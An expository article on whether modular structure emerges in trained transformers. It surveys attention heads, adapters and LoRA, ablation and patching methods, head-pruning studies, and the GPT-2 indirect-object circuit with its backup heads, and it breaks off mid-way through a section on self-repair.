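# Whether modular structure emerges in trained transformers: attention heads and adapters as task-specific units

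## Heads, adapters and what counts as a module

Modularity is the degree to which separate parts of a neural network carry out separate functions. Developers train transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, by adjusting all the weights together toward one objective. They do not assign arithmetic to one part and French to another. Yet switching off a few parts of a trained model can ruin one ability and leave others nearly intact. Developers can also add small sets of new weights, called adapters, after training, and store and swap them by task. Researchers have described transformers as modular for both reasons, but whether they are modular remains an open question. The answer depends on how modularity is defined and, in particular, on whether different tasks take distinct pathways through a model.

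### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. In the first transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each vector had 512 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. All the parts share this stream, which does no computing itself, and layers affect one another only through it.

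*Attention heads* are the parts that move information between positions. A layer contains several of them side by side, eight in the original design. At each position a head forms three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares one position's query with the keys at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the vectors for all positions stacked into matrices, the formula is

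$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(QW_i^Q)(KW_i^K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)VW_i^V$$

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\ldots,\mathrm{head}_h)\,W^O$$

Here the W matrices are learned weights and d_k is the dimension of each key vector, 64 in the original model. When a layer attends to its own input, Q, K and V are all the same residual-stream vectors.

Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the concatenated heads by W^O, as in the second line, is equivalent to multiplying each head by its own block of W^O and summing the results. Each head therefore adds its own term to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in its layer. A researcher can delete one head without changing the rest of its layer, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute to the architecture.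 Because this separability does not come from training, it is no evidence that the heads have separate functions.

The feed-forward part, or *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and moves nothing between tokens:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The entries of the inner vector, max(0, xW₁ + b₁), are the MLP block's *neurons*. The original transformer had 2,048 per block. *Component* means a whole head or MLP block, not a single neuron.

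A head usually works in a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. But Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one. Much of what those neurons write has to overlap, and nothing in the architecture keeps information for different tasks separate.

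### Adapters and LoRA

An *adapter* is a small set of trainable weights that a developer adds to a pretrained model to fit it to a task or a language, while the original weights stay frozen. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) proposed the bottleneck version in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. A down-projection shrinks a vector of d numbers to a much shorter one of m numbers, a nonlinear function f acts on the short vector, and an up-projection stretches it back to d. The adapter then adds the result to the vector it started from:

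$$\mathrm{adapter}(h) = h + W_{up}\,f(W_{down}\,h + b_{down}) + b_{up}$$

One adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, which comes to 66,112 for d = 512 and m = 64. Houlsby and colleagues put two in every layer, one after the attention heads and one after the MLP block, just before the output of each joins the residual stream. They initialize the projections close to zero, so at first the adapter passes its input through almost unchanged and the model behaves as it did before the adapters were added.

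LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no layers at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an existing weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction to it in the form of two thin matrices, B and A:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the correction BA is zero when training begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288. At a rank of four, the file for one adapted task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can merge the correction into the model by storing W₀ + BA as one matrix, and can later switch tasks by subtracting BA and adding another task's correction, B′A′.

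### Separate weights and separate functions

*Modular Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, defines modularity as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components of a system and the functions they perform. Each module has one purpose, and the system reuses it whenever that purpose comes up. Designers can build modularity in by supplying the modules, a routing function that selects among them for each input or task, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. The routing may follow a fixed rule, such as using the Swahili adapter for Swahili text, or the network may learn it. Researchers can also train an ordinary network and check whether a correspondence between parts and functions has formed on its own.

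Adapters' weights are separate from the rest of the model by design. In *AdapterHub*, which presents their library for sharing adapters, Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes adapters modular. Because the layers around an adapter are frozen, it must learn to produce output that the next layer can use, so users can stack adapters or replace one with another. They cite successful combinations of separately trained language and task adapters. These results are evidence only about combining adapters, and the researchers acknowledge that an adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

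Separate storage is weaker evidence of modularity. A LoRA correction starts as a file that a user can delete, and merging spreads it through a weight matrix without changing the function the model computes. Any modularity in what the correction does therefore cannot depend on the file. An adapter's weights could be perfectly separate even if the adapter affected other tasks, or if adapters for two different tasks made nearly the same change. Whether an adapter's function is separate is an open question that only experiments on trained adapters can settle.

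*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) offers some reason not to assume that structurally separate parts have separate functions. Béna and Goodman built a network from two sub-networks of 100 neurons each and showed each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half needed to send the other only one bit, odd or even, so the two could have divided the work cleanly. Béna and Goodman then varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and used three measures of how far each half had specialised in its own digit. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained. These were tiny recurrent networks, not transformers. Still, the halves were mostly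 entangled in function despite being separate on the wiring diagram, and a transformer's parts all communicate through one wide residual stream.

Functions can also separate where the architecture has no built-in boundary. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* that neurons specialised in the same function cluster together, and that disturbing a cluster's activations markedly affected its function. Such claims need a definition of a module based on what it does. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) argues for this kind of definition over those based on which neurons fire together or connect densely. It separately scores whether a network uses different weights for different functions and whether it reuses the same weights when a function recurs.

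Evidence of modularity also depends on which units are examined. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tested whether they could impair either of two tasks with nothing in common while sparing the other. In one type of network, removing the neurons most associated with each task scored 0.00 on their index of selective damage. When they searched instead for directions in the network's activity, each a mixture of many neurons, the score rose to 0.47. The tasks were separable, but not by selecting individual neurons. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports a similar result for transformers trained on artificial sequences that require several independent computations. The model represented these computations in non-overlapping subspaces of the residual stream, but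 the heads were not necessarily divided the same way. Failing to find one head per task therefore does not rule out other forms of modularity.

### Necessity, specificity, sufficiency and portability

Claims that part of a transformer is a module mostly concern four properties. A part can have any one of them without the others.

A part is *necessary* for a task if removing it makes the model worse at that task. This shows that the model uses the part for the task, but the model may also use it for other tasks. A part that every computation needs will pass this test for any task.

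*Specificity* would make a pathway distinct. A part is specific to a task if it is linked to that task much more strongly than it is to other tasks, or than other parts are to that task. Neuroscientists have a demanding standard for specificity, the *double dissociation*, which Saha and colleagues carry over to artificial networks. It requires that damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse.

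A part of a model is *sufficient* for a task if it still performs the task with the rest of the model disabled, which means it contains the complete pathway. This is a demanding test for a few heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of heads that were necessary for certain abilities, but the model also performed badly when they kept those heads and switched off most of the others.

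*Portability* means that a part, or its activation, keeps its function when a researcher moves it to a new prompt or combines it with other parts. This is probably the first thing a programmer would expect of a module. Quirke (2026) argues in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that portability needs its own test, because a head may matter for a task and contain readable information about it without being able to carry the task's computation into another prompt.

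Necessity and specificity together would support the claim that two tasks use different pathways through the model. The other two criteria are needed to show that a pathway contains a component that could be extracted and reused elsewhere.

### How researchers remove parts

To test whether a part of a network is necessary, researchers replace its output with another value and measure the effect. This is called *ablation*. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros. It is simple, but as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, most networks were never trained with all-zero outputs, so some of the damage may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input. *Mean ablation* uses the part's average output over a dataset. *Resample ablation* uses the part's output on another input, and researchers average the damage over many such draws.

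Mean ablation and resample ablation can behave quite differently. For example, a head might output +1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural. If the two cases are equally common, mean ablation replaces the head's output with 0, a value it never produces. Resample ablation replaces it with +1 or −1, which are both normal outputs, but the replacement is wrong for the sentence about half the time.

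Removing any large enough set of parts will hurt a model, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a random control set: the same number of parts, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from outside the set under study. Their measure of necessity is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the studied set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

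Suppose a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set and 30% without the studied set. The studied set's necessity is then (70 − 30)/80, or 0.5. Ablation can understate a part's importance because later parts sometimes compensate for the missing one within the same run, an effect called self-repair.

### Patching, probes and overlap

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model, rather than deleting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with an example about landmarks. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one part's activation with the saved one, lets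 all later parts compute from the altered value, and measures how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The experimenter repeats this for every part of interest. Because the prompts share their language and form, a shift points to parts that deal with the landmark. The method misses parts that would act identically on both prompts, even if the task depends on them.

The direction of the swap matters. Suppose the clean prompt produces the behaviour under study and the corrupted prompt does not. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with a toy circuit. If the behaviour requires both A and B, noising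 either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is still intact.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this point for a simplified model. When several parts each carry enough signal to flip the output, patching in any one of them succeeds, but removing any one of them has no effect. In general, neither result puts a limit on the other. "Enough to restore" is also a weaker sense of sufficiency than the one defined above, because the rest of the model still runs and contributes to the output in a denoising experiment.

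Patching parts one at a time requires a fresh run for each. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components, which is manageable, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. *Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with an estimate. It records each part's activation a on the clean and corrupted prompts and uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's score M changes as a changes:

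$$\text{estimated effect} \approx (a_{corrupted} - a_{clean}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

One gradient calculation covers every part of the model. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with a. This may be far off for a large change, so one of the two methods Li and Subramani use averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

Researchers usually use these scores to identify a *circuit*, a subset of parts that they consider causally responsible for a behaviour. They can compare two circuits by their *overlap*, or Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Two circuits of 20 heads each that share 10 heads have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. A low overlap suggests separate pathways, although a part that appears in only one circuit may still matter to both tasks.

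A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a prompt's label, such as addition or subtraction, from a part's activations. The researcher trains it on activations recorded from many labeled prompts, without intervening on the model. High accuracy on new prompts means that the information is present in the activations and easy to extract, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Comparing along a row and down a column

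Specificity involves two comparisons, which can give conflicting results. In a hypothetical model, a researcher has linked one set of heads to arithmetic and another to translation. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each set.

| Heads removed | Fall in arithmetic | Fall in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic set | 40 | 5 |
| Translation set | 38 | 6 |

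Removing the arithmetic set lowers the arithmetic score by 40 points, but removing the translation set lowers it by 38. The most likely explanation is that arithmetic in this model is fragile and collapses when almost any group of heads is removed, while translation is robust. That difference between the tasks would also explain why removing the arithmetic set lowers the translation score by only 5 points, so the top row alone does not show that those heads are devoted to arithmetic.

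The column can mislead as well. Suppose removing the arithmetic set lowered scores by 40 points on both tasks, and removing the translation set lowered them by 5 on both. The arithmetic column, at 40 against 5, would suggest that the arithmetic set is specialized for arithmetic, when it is equally important for both tasks. A double dissociation rules out both mistakes, because removing each set has to damage its own task more than it damages the other task, and more than removing the other set does.

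Published studies differ on whether to compare along the row or down the column. Bair and colleagues compare along the row, calling a head task-specific if removing it badly hurts one task and barely affects unrelated ones. Quirke's selectivity score is also a row comparison, the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other. Li and Subramani's *specificity gap* is a column comparison, the damage to a task from removing its own circuit minus the average damage to it from removing other tasks' circuits. On the accuracy figures in the invented table, the arithmetic set has a selectivity score of 35 points, but arithmetic has a specificity gap of only 2. Comparing the set with a random control set of equal size is also a column comparison, because the control adds another row to the table. If removing random heads also lowered this model's arithmetic accuracy by 37 points,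 there would be little reason to call the arithmetic set special.

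## Pruning attention heads from translation models and BERT

In May 2019, two groups of researchers reported that they could delete a large share of the attention heads in a trained transformer with little loss of quality. One group also found that the heads whose removal reduced quality more tended to have recognisable functions. This suggested that a transformer might contain a few specialised heads and many redundant ones. Later researchers have both built on that idea and disputed it.

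Both groups studied translation models with the original two-part design, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. These models have three types of attention: self-attention within the encoder, self-attention within the decoder, and encoder-decoder attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. One group also studied BERT, a 2018 encoder-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. BERT first learns to fill in masked words, and developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on one task at a time.

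### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and concentrated on the encoder's 48 heads. They began by ranking the heads in each layer with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score of the model's top choice for the next token and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the neurons according to how much each contributed. A few heads in every layer received far more relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues looked at where these heads directed their attention and identified three types:

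- A *positional* head gives its largest attention weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the previous or the next token.
- A *syntactic* head gives its largest weight to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's object. It has to beat, by at least 10%, a rule that always guesses the most common relative position for that relation.
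- A *rare-word* head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Each model had one, in the first layer, with more relevance than any other head there.

In the English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the positional rule. For finding a noun's adjective, the figures were 74% and 72%, so a head that seems to follow grammar may only be following word order.

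The ranking left open whether the other heads were useless or were doing something harder to recognise. To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a learned gate g between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead} = \mathrm{Concat}(g_1\,\mathrm{head}_1,\ldots,g_h\,\mathrm{head}_h)\,W^O$$

A gate belongs to its head and does not vary with the sentence. The natural way to encourage pruning would be to penalise the number of gates that are not zero, but a count changes in jumps and gives no gradient to train on. Voita and colleagues therefore drew each gate at random during training, from a distribution that can produce exactly 0 or exactly 1, and trained the distribution's parameters φ. The penalty is the expected number of open gates:

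$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{xent}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{h}\bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0\mid\phi_i)\bigr)$$

L_xent is the ordinary translation loss, θ stands for the model's weights, and a larger λ closes more gates. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could delete the heads with closed gates and run the remaining model as a normal transformer.

Voita and colleagues measured the effect of pruning in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English–Russian model, and the score fell by 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, they removed 44 and it fell by 0.25. Positional and syntactic heads lasted longest. The rare-word head was still present when 17 heads remained, but Voita and colleagues do not list it among the last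 heads removed. As more heads were removed, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations too.

### Removing heads without retraining

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) set heads to zero in trained models without changing the weights, whereas Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed. In an English–French model with 96 encoder self-attention heads, removing one head at a time changed the BLEU score significantly for only eight of them, and the score rose for four of those eight.

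The researchers then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Most layers of the translation model also worked with one head, but reducing its last encoder-decoder layer to one head lowered the model's BLEU score by more than 13 points from 36. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best head using the same data they tested on. When they chose it on separate data, they could still reduce half of the translation model's layers to one head without a significant loss.

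Each of these experiments left the other layers intact. To prune across the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked heads by a gradient-based importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^T\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Att_h(x) is the head's output on input x, and 𝓛 is the model's loss. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output were set to zero, much as attribution patching does. The absolute value prevents inputs where the head helps from cancelling inputs where it hurts. Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could prune about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply when they pruned more.

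The effect of pruning depended heavily on the type of attention. The translation model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either type of self-attention, but it failed badly once more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads were removed. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all three types, the model likewise lost encoder self-attention heads first. This is probably because encoder-decoder attention is the decoder's only access to the source sentence, so translation depends on it whatever the individual heads have learned. The model's need for these heads as a group doesn't show that any one of them is specialized.

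Michel and colleagues also found that heads become unequal in importance during training. In a smaller German–English model, pruning after the first or second pass through the data lowered the translation score in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the unpruned model's score.

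### BERT heads that track grammatical relations

A month later, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) reported in *What Does BERT Look At?* that some of BERT's heads tracked grammar, although the model had not been trained on grammatical labels. They treated each of the 144 heads as a ready-made classifier whose prediction for a word is the other word that receives the most attention. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text and with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

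| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed-distance baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and noun modifier | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some of these margins are large, but they are the best cases. No head did well on grammar as a whole, and heads did not match relations one to one, since a single head in the fourth layer was the best at four different relations. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) also found heads in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, that specialized in individual relations, but none that worked as a general parser. Fine-tuning did not substantially change the relations they could extract.

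Clark and colleagues also noticed that in the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a text segment. Changing the amount of attention on [SEP] had little estimated effect on BERT's output from the fifth layer up, so they suspect that attending to it works as a no-op when a head's relation is absent. If they are right, the head contributes only for the words it applies to, which would be routing on a very small scale. But they did not ablate any heads, and their accuracies measure only where attention goes, so BERT might perform its tasks without using these heads.

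### Whether different tasks keep the same heads

If the components that survive pruning are modules for a task, repeated pruning for that task should keep the same components. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested this on the nine language-understanding tasks in the GLUE benchmark. They fine-tuned BERT on each task five times, changing only the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. They then pruned heads and MLP blocks using Michel and colleagues' score, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

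The five runs often kept different heads. Agreement between runs on which heads survived, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.15 and 0.32 depending on the task, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this to most heads having similarly low importance scores, so that it hardly matters which of them is pruned next.

The heads that survived pruning overlapped between tasks more than expected by chance, but tasks of the same type did not always share more heads. For example, one paraphrase recognition task shared fewer surviving heads with another paraphrase task than with an inference task. Surviving all five runs was also almost uncorrelated (0.015) with having an attention pattern complex enough to encode grammar.

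*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) found more consistency, with BERT's important heads roughly the same across similar datasets. The two findings may be compatible, because that paper correlated importance scores, and a few heads with consistently high scores can produce a good correlation even if the many low-scoring heads change rank from run to run. Michel and colleagues had found something similar with two test sets for the same task, where the effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5. Neither result is evidence that different tasks have their own heads. If anything, both suggest that there is a core of heads that matter widely.

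### Are the surviving heads specialised modules?

In at least one idealised setting, the heads that remain after pruning are specialised modules. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model whose data contain F hidden features. With H heads and either of two modified forms of softmax, training produces roughly one head per feature, and about H − F heads can be removed without significant loss. The division is less clear in trained language models, so being able to prune most of their heads does not establish that the rest are specialised modules.

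One problem is redundancy. If two heads do the same job, a researcher can remove either but not both, and the one that remains will look indispensable only because the other has gone. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention patterns, so duplicates are plausible. (Self-repair can also disguise how much a head matters.)

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, measured how much the choice of survivors can vary. They put learned gates on the heads of four Llama 3 language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and kept all the original weights frozen. The gates G minimise

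$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where the first term is small when the gated model predicts the right text y for a prompt x. In the second term, σ⁻¹ rises with the gate's value, so a positive λ nudges gates open and a negative λ nudges them shut. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates both ways. A head that stays open under pressure to close helps the task, one that stays shut under pressure to open interferes with it, and one that follows the pressure is irrelevant.

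They repeated this with ten random seeds. On questions about syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads, depending on the model, counted as helpful in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% did so in every run. Many different small sets of heads were enough for the task, with the MLP blocks still running, and whether a given head was needed depended on which others were present. Nam and colleagues call this low modularity. Results for mathematics were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads helpful in every run. A variant of the method also separated heads for following instructions from heads for learning from examples in the prompt, and the researchers could suppress one ability without disrupting the other. Some heads do have separate functions, but surviving a single round of pruning is poor evidence that a head has one.

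Retraining weakens the inference further, because it changes the heads under study. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that findings about the heads left after pruning need not hold for the same heads in the original model. In Voita and colleagues' experiment, for example, positional heads took on grammatical functions. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (2020), Budhraja, Pande and colleagues fine-tuned models after pruning and found that the remaining heads compensated roughly equally, which one would not expect of specialized heads.

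Prasanna and colleagues' results show how much retraining can improve a pruned model's accuracy. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, the inference task. The full model scores 84%, and always guessing the most common answer scores 35%. "Retrained" means they reset the kept parts to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again.

| Heads and MLP blocks kept | Pruned only (%) | Retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
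| Survivors of one pruning run | 76 | 80 |
| Random set of the same size | 64 | 79 |
| Set drawn first from the pruned parts | 60 | 80 |
| Only those that survived all five runs | 34 | 76 |
| Equally small set of the least likely survivors | 32 | 77 |

On their own, the parts of BERT that survived every pruning run did no better than guessing, although they look like the best candidates for an inference module. After retraining they did well, but so did the parts that pruning had rejected most often. Prasanna and colleagues saw roughly this pattern for these very small sets on six of the nine tasks. One exception was judging whether a sentence is grammatical. After retraining, the consistent survivors reached 0.49 on a correlation measure for that task, while the rejected parts reached only 0.13. For most of the tasks, though, good performance after retraining is stronger evidence of how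 trainable BERT's parts are than of what they did before.

The translation experiments also had only one target task, so they can show that one head matters more to translation than another, but not how much a head matters to other tasks. Voita and colleagues call a head specialised when its attention follows a recognisable pattern, such as attending to the previous word. But attending to the previous word could be useful for almost anything a language model does.

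A head can also be useless for one task and valuable for another. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves a task, and tested them on held-out examples. In one case, removing heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of the small language model SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5%. They also proved that when a simplified attention model is trained on two tasks that need opposite treatment of the same feature, training can concentrate that feature in one head. Pruning that head to help one task then harms the other. By 2026, researchers studying language models, including Bair and colleagues, had moved from asking which heads can be removed to asking which tasks depend on which heads.

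## A circuit of heads in GPT-2, with backups and reuse

Deleting heads shows which of them a task needs, but not what each one does or how they work together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Interpretability in the Wild* for a narrow task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

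A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the *logit difference*, which in this example is Mary's logit minus John's. Across 100,000 prompts with different names, places and objects, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

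### How the heads find the right name

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, of seven types, that carry out roughly this procedure. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
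| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and record the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", pick up this record and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
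| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads control that attention by changing the name movers' queries. The negative name movers make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### How path patching established the roles

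Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it cannot separate a head's direct contribution from what later heads do with its output. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced *path patching*, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one chosen receiver. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and save all activations.
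3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from run 2 and hold every other head at its output from run 1. Save the value that the receiver computes under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to that saved value. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching any of three heads sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, gave the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head.

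Next they made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". To find out what information these heads carry, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where S_pos is 1 if the heads carry the correct position for the repeated name and −1 if they carry the other name's position. S_tok is 1 for the correct name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. With both inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads mostly pass on a pointer to the repeated name, and its identity matters less.

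A third round of patching, with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, identified the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in false position information from these heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence named John instead.

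### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, taking the averages from sentences with three unrelated names. They write F(C) for the average logit difference of the circuit C run this way, and F(M) for that of the full model M. They then applied three criteria:

- *Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform like the full model. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.
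- *Completeness* requires the two to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For any set K of heads from the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. It was small for random sets and for whole types of head, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.
- *Minimality* requires every head to matter in some setting. For each head, the researchers found a set K such that, once K was gone, removing that head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

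The high faithfulness score is evidence that these heads are sufficient for the task, but only with all the MLP blocks running. The model could not do the task once the researchers removed every MLP block after the first. The circuit failed the completeness test, so heads outside it also contribute, which faithfulness alone would not have revealed. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, although it was easier to prove incomplete.

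### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they removed all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating path patching showed that other heads were now writing the answer. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, and the other four had attended to the names in different ways. One negative name mover even began to favour the correct answer.

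Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* showed that backups can form without dropout. In that paper, a Google DeepMind team gave factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, to a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and ablated one whole attention layer at a time.

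The team compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its *direct effect* is what it adds straight to the answer's logit. Its *total effect* is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

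Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

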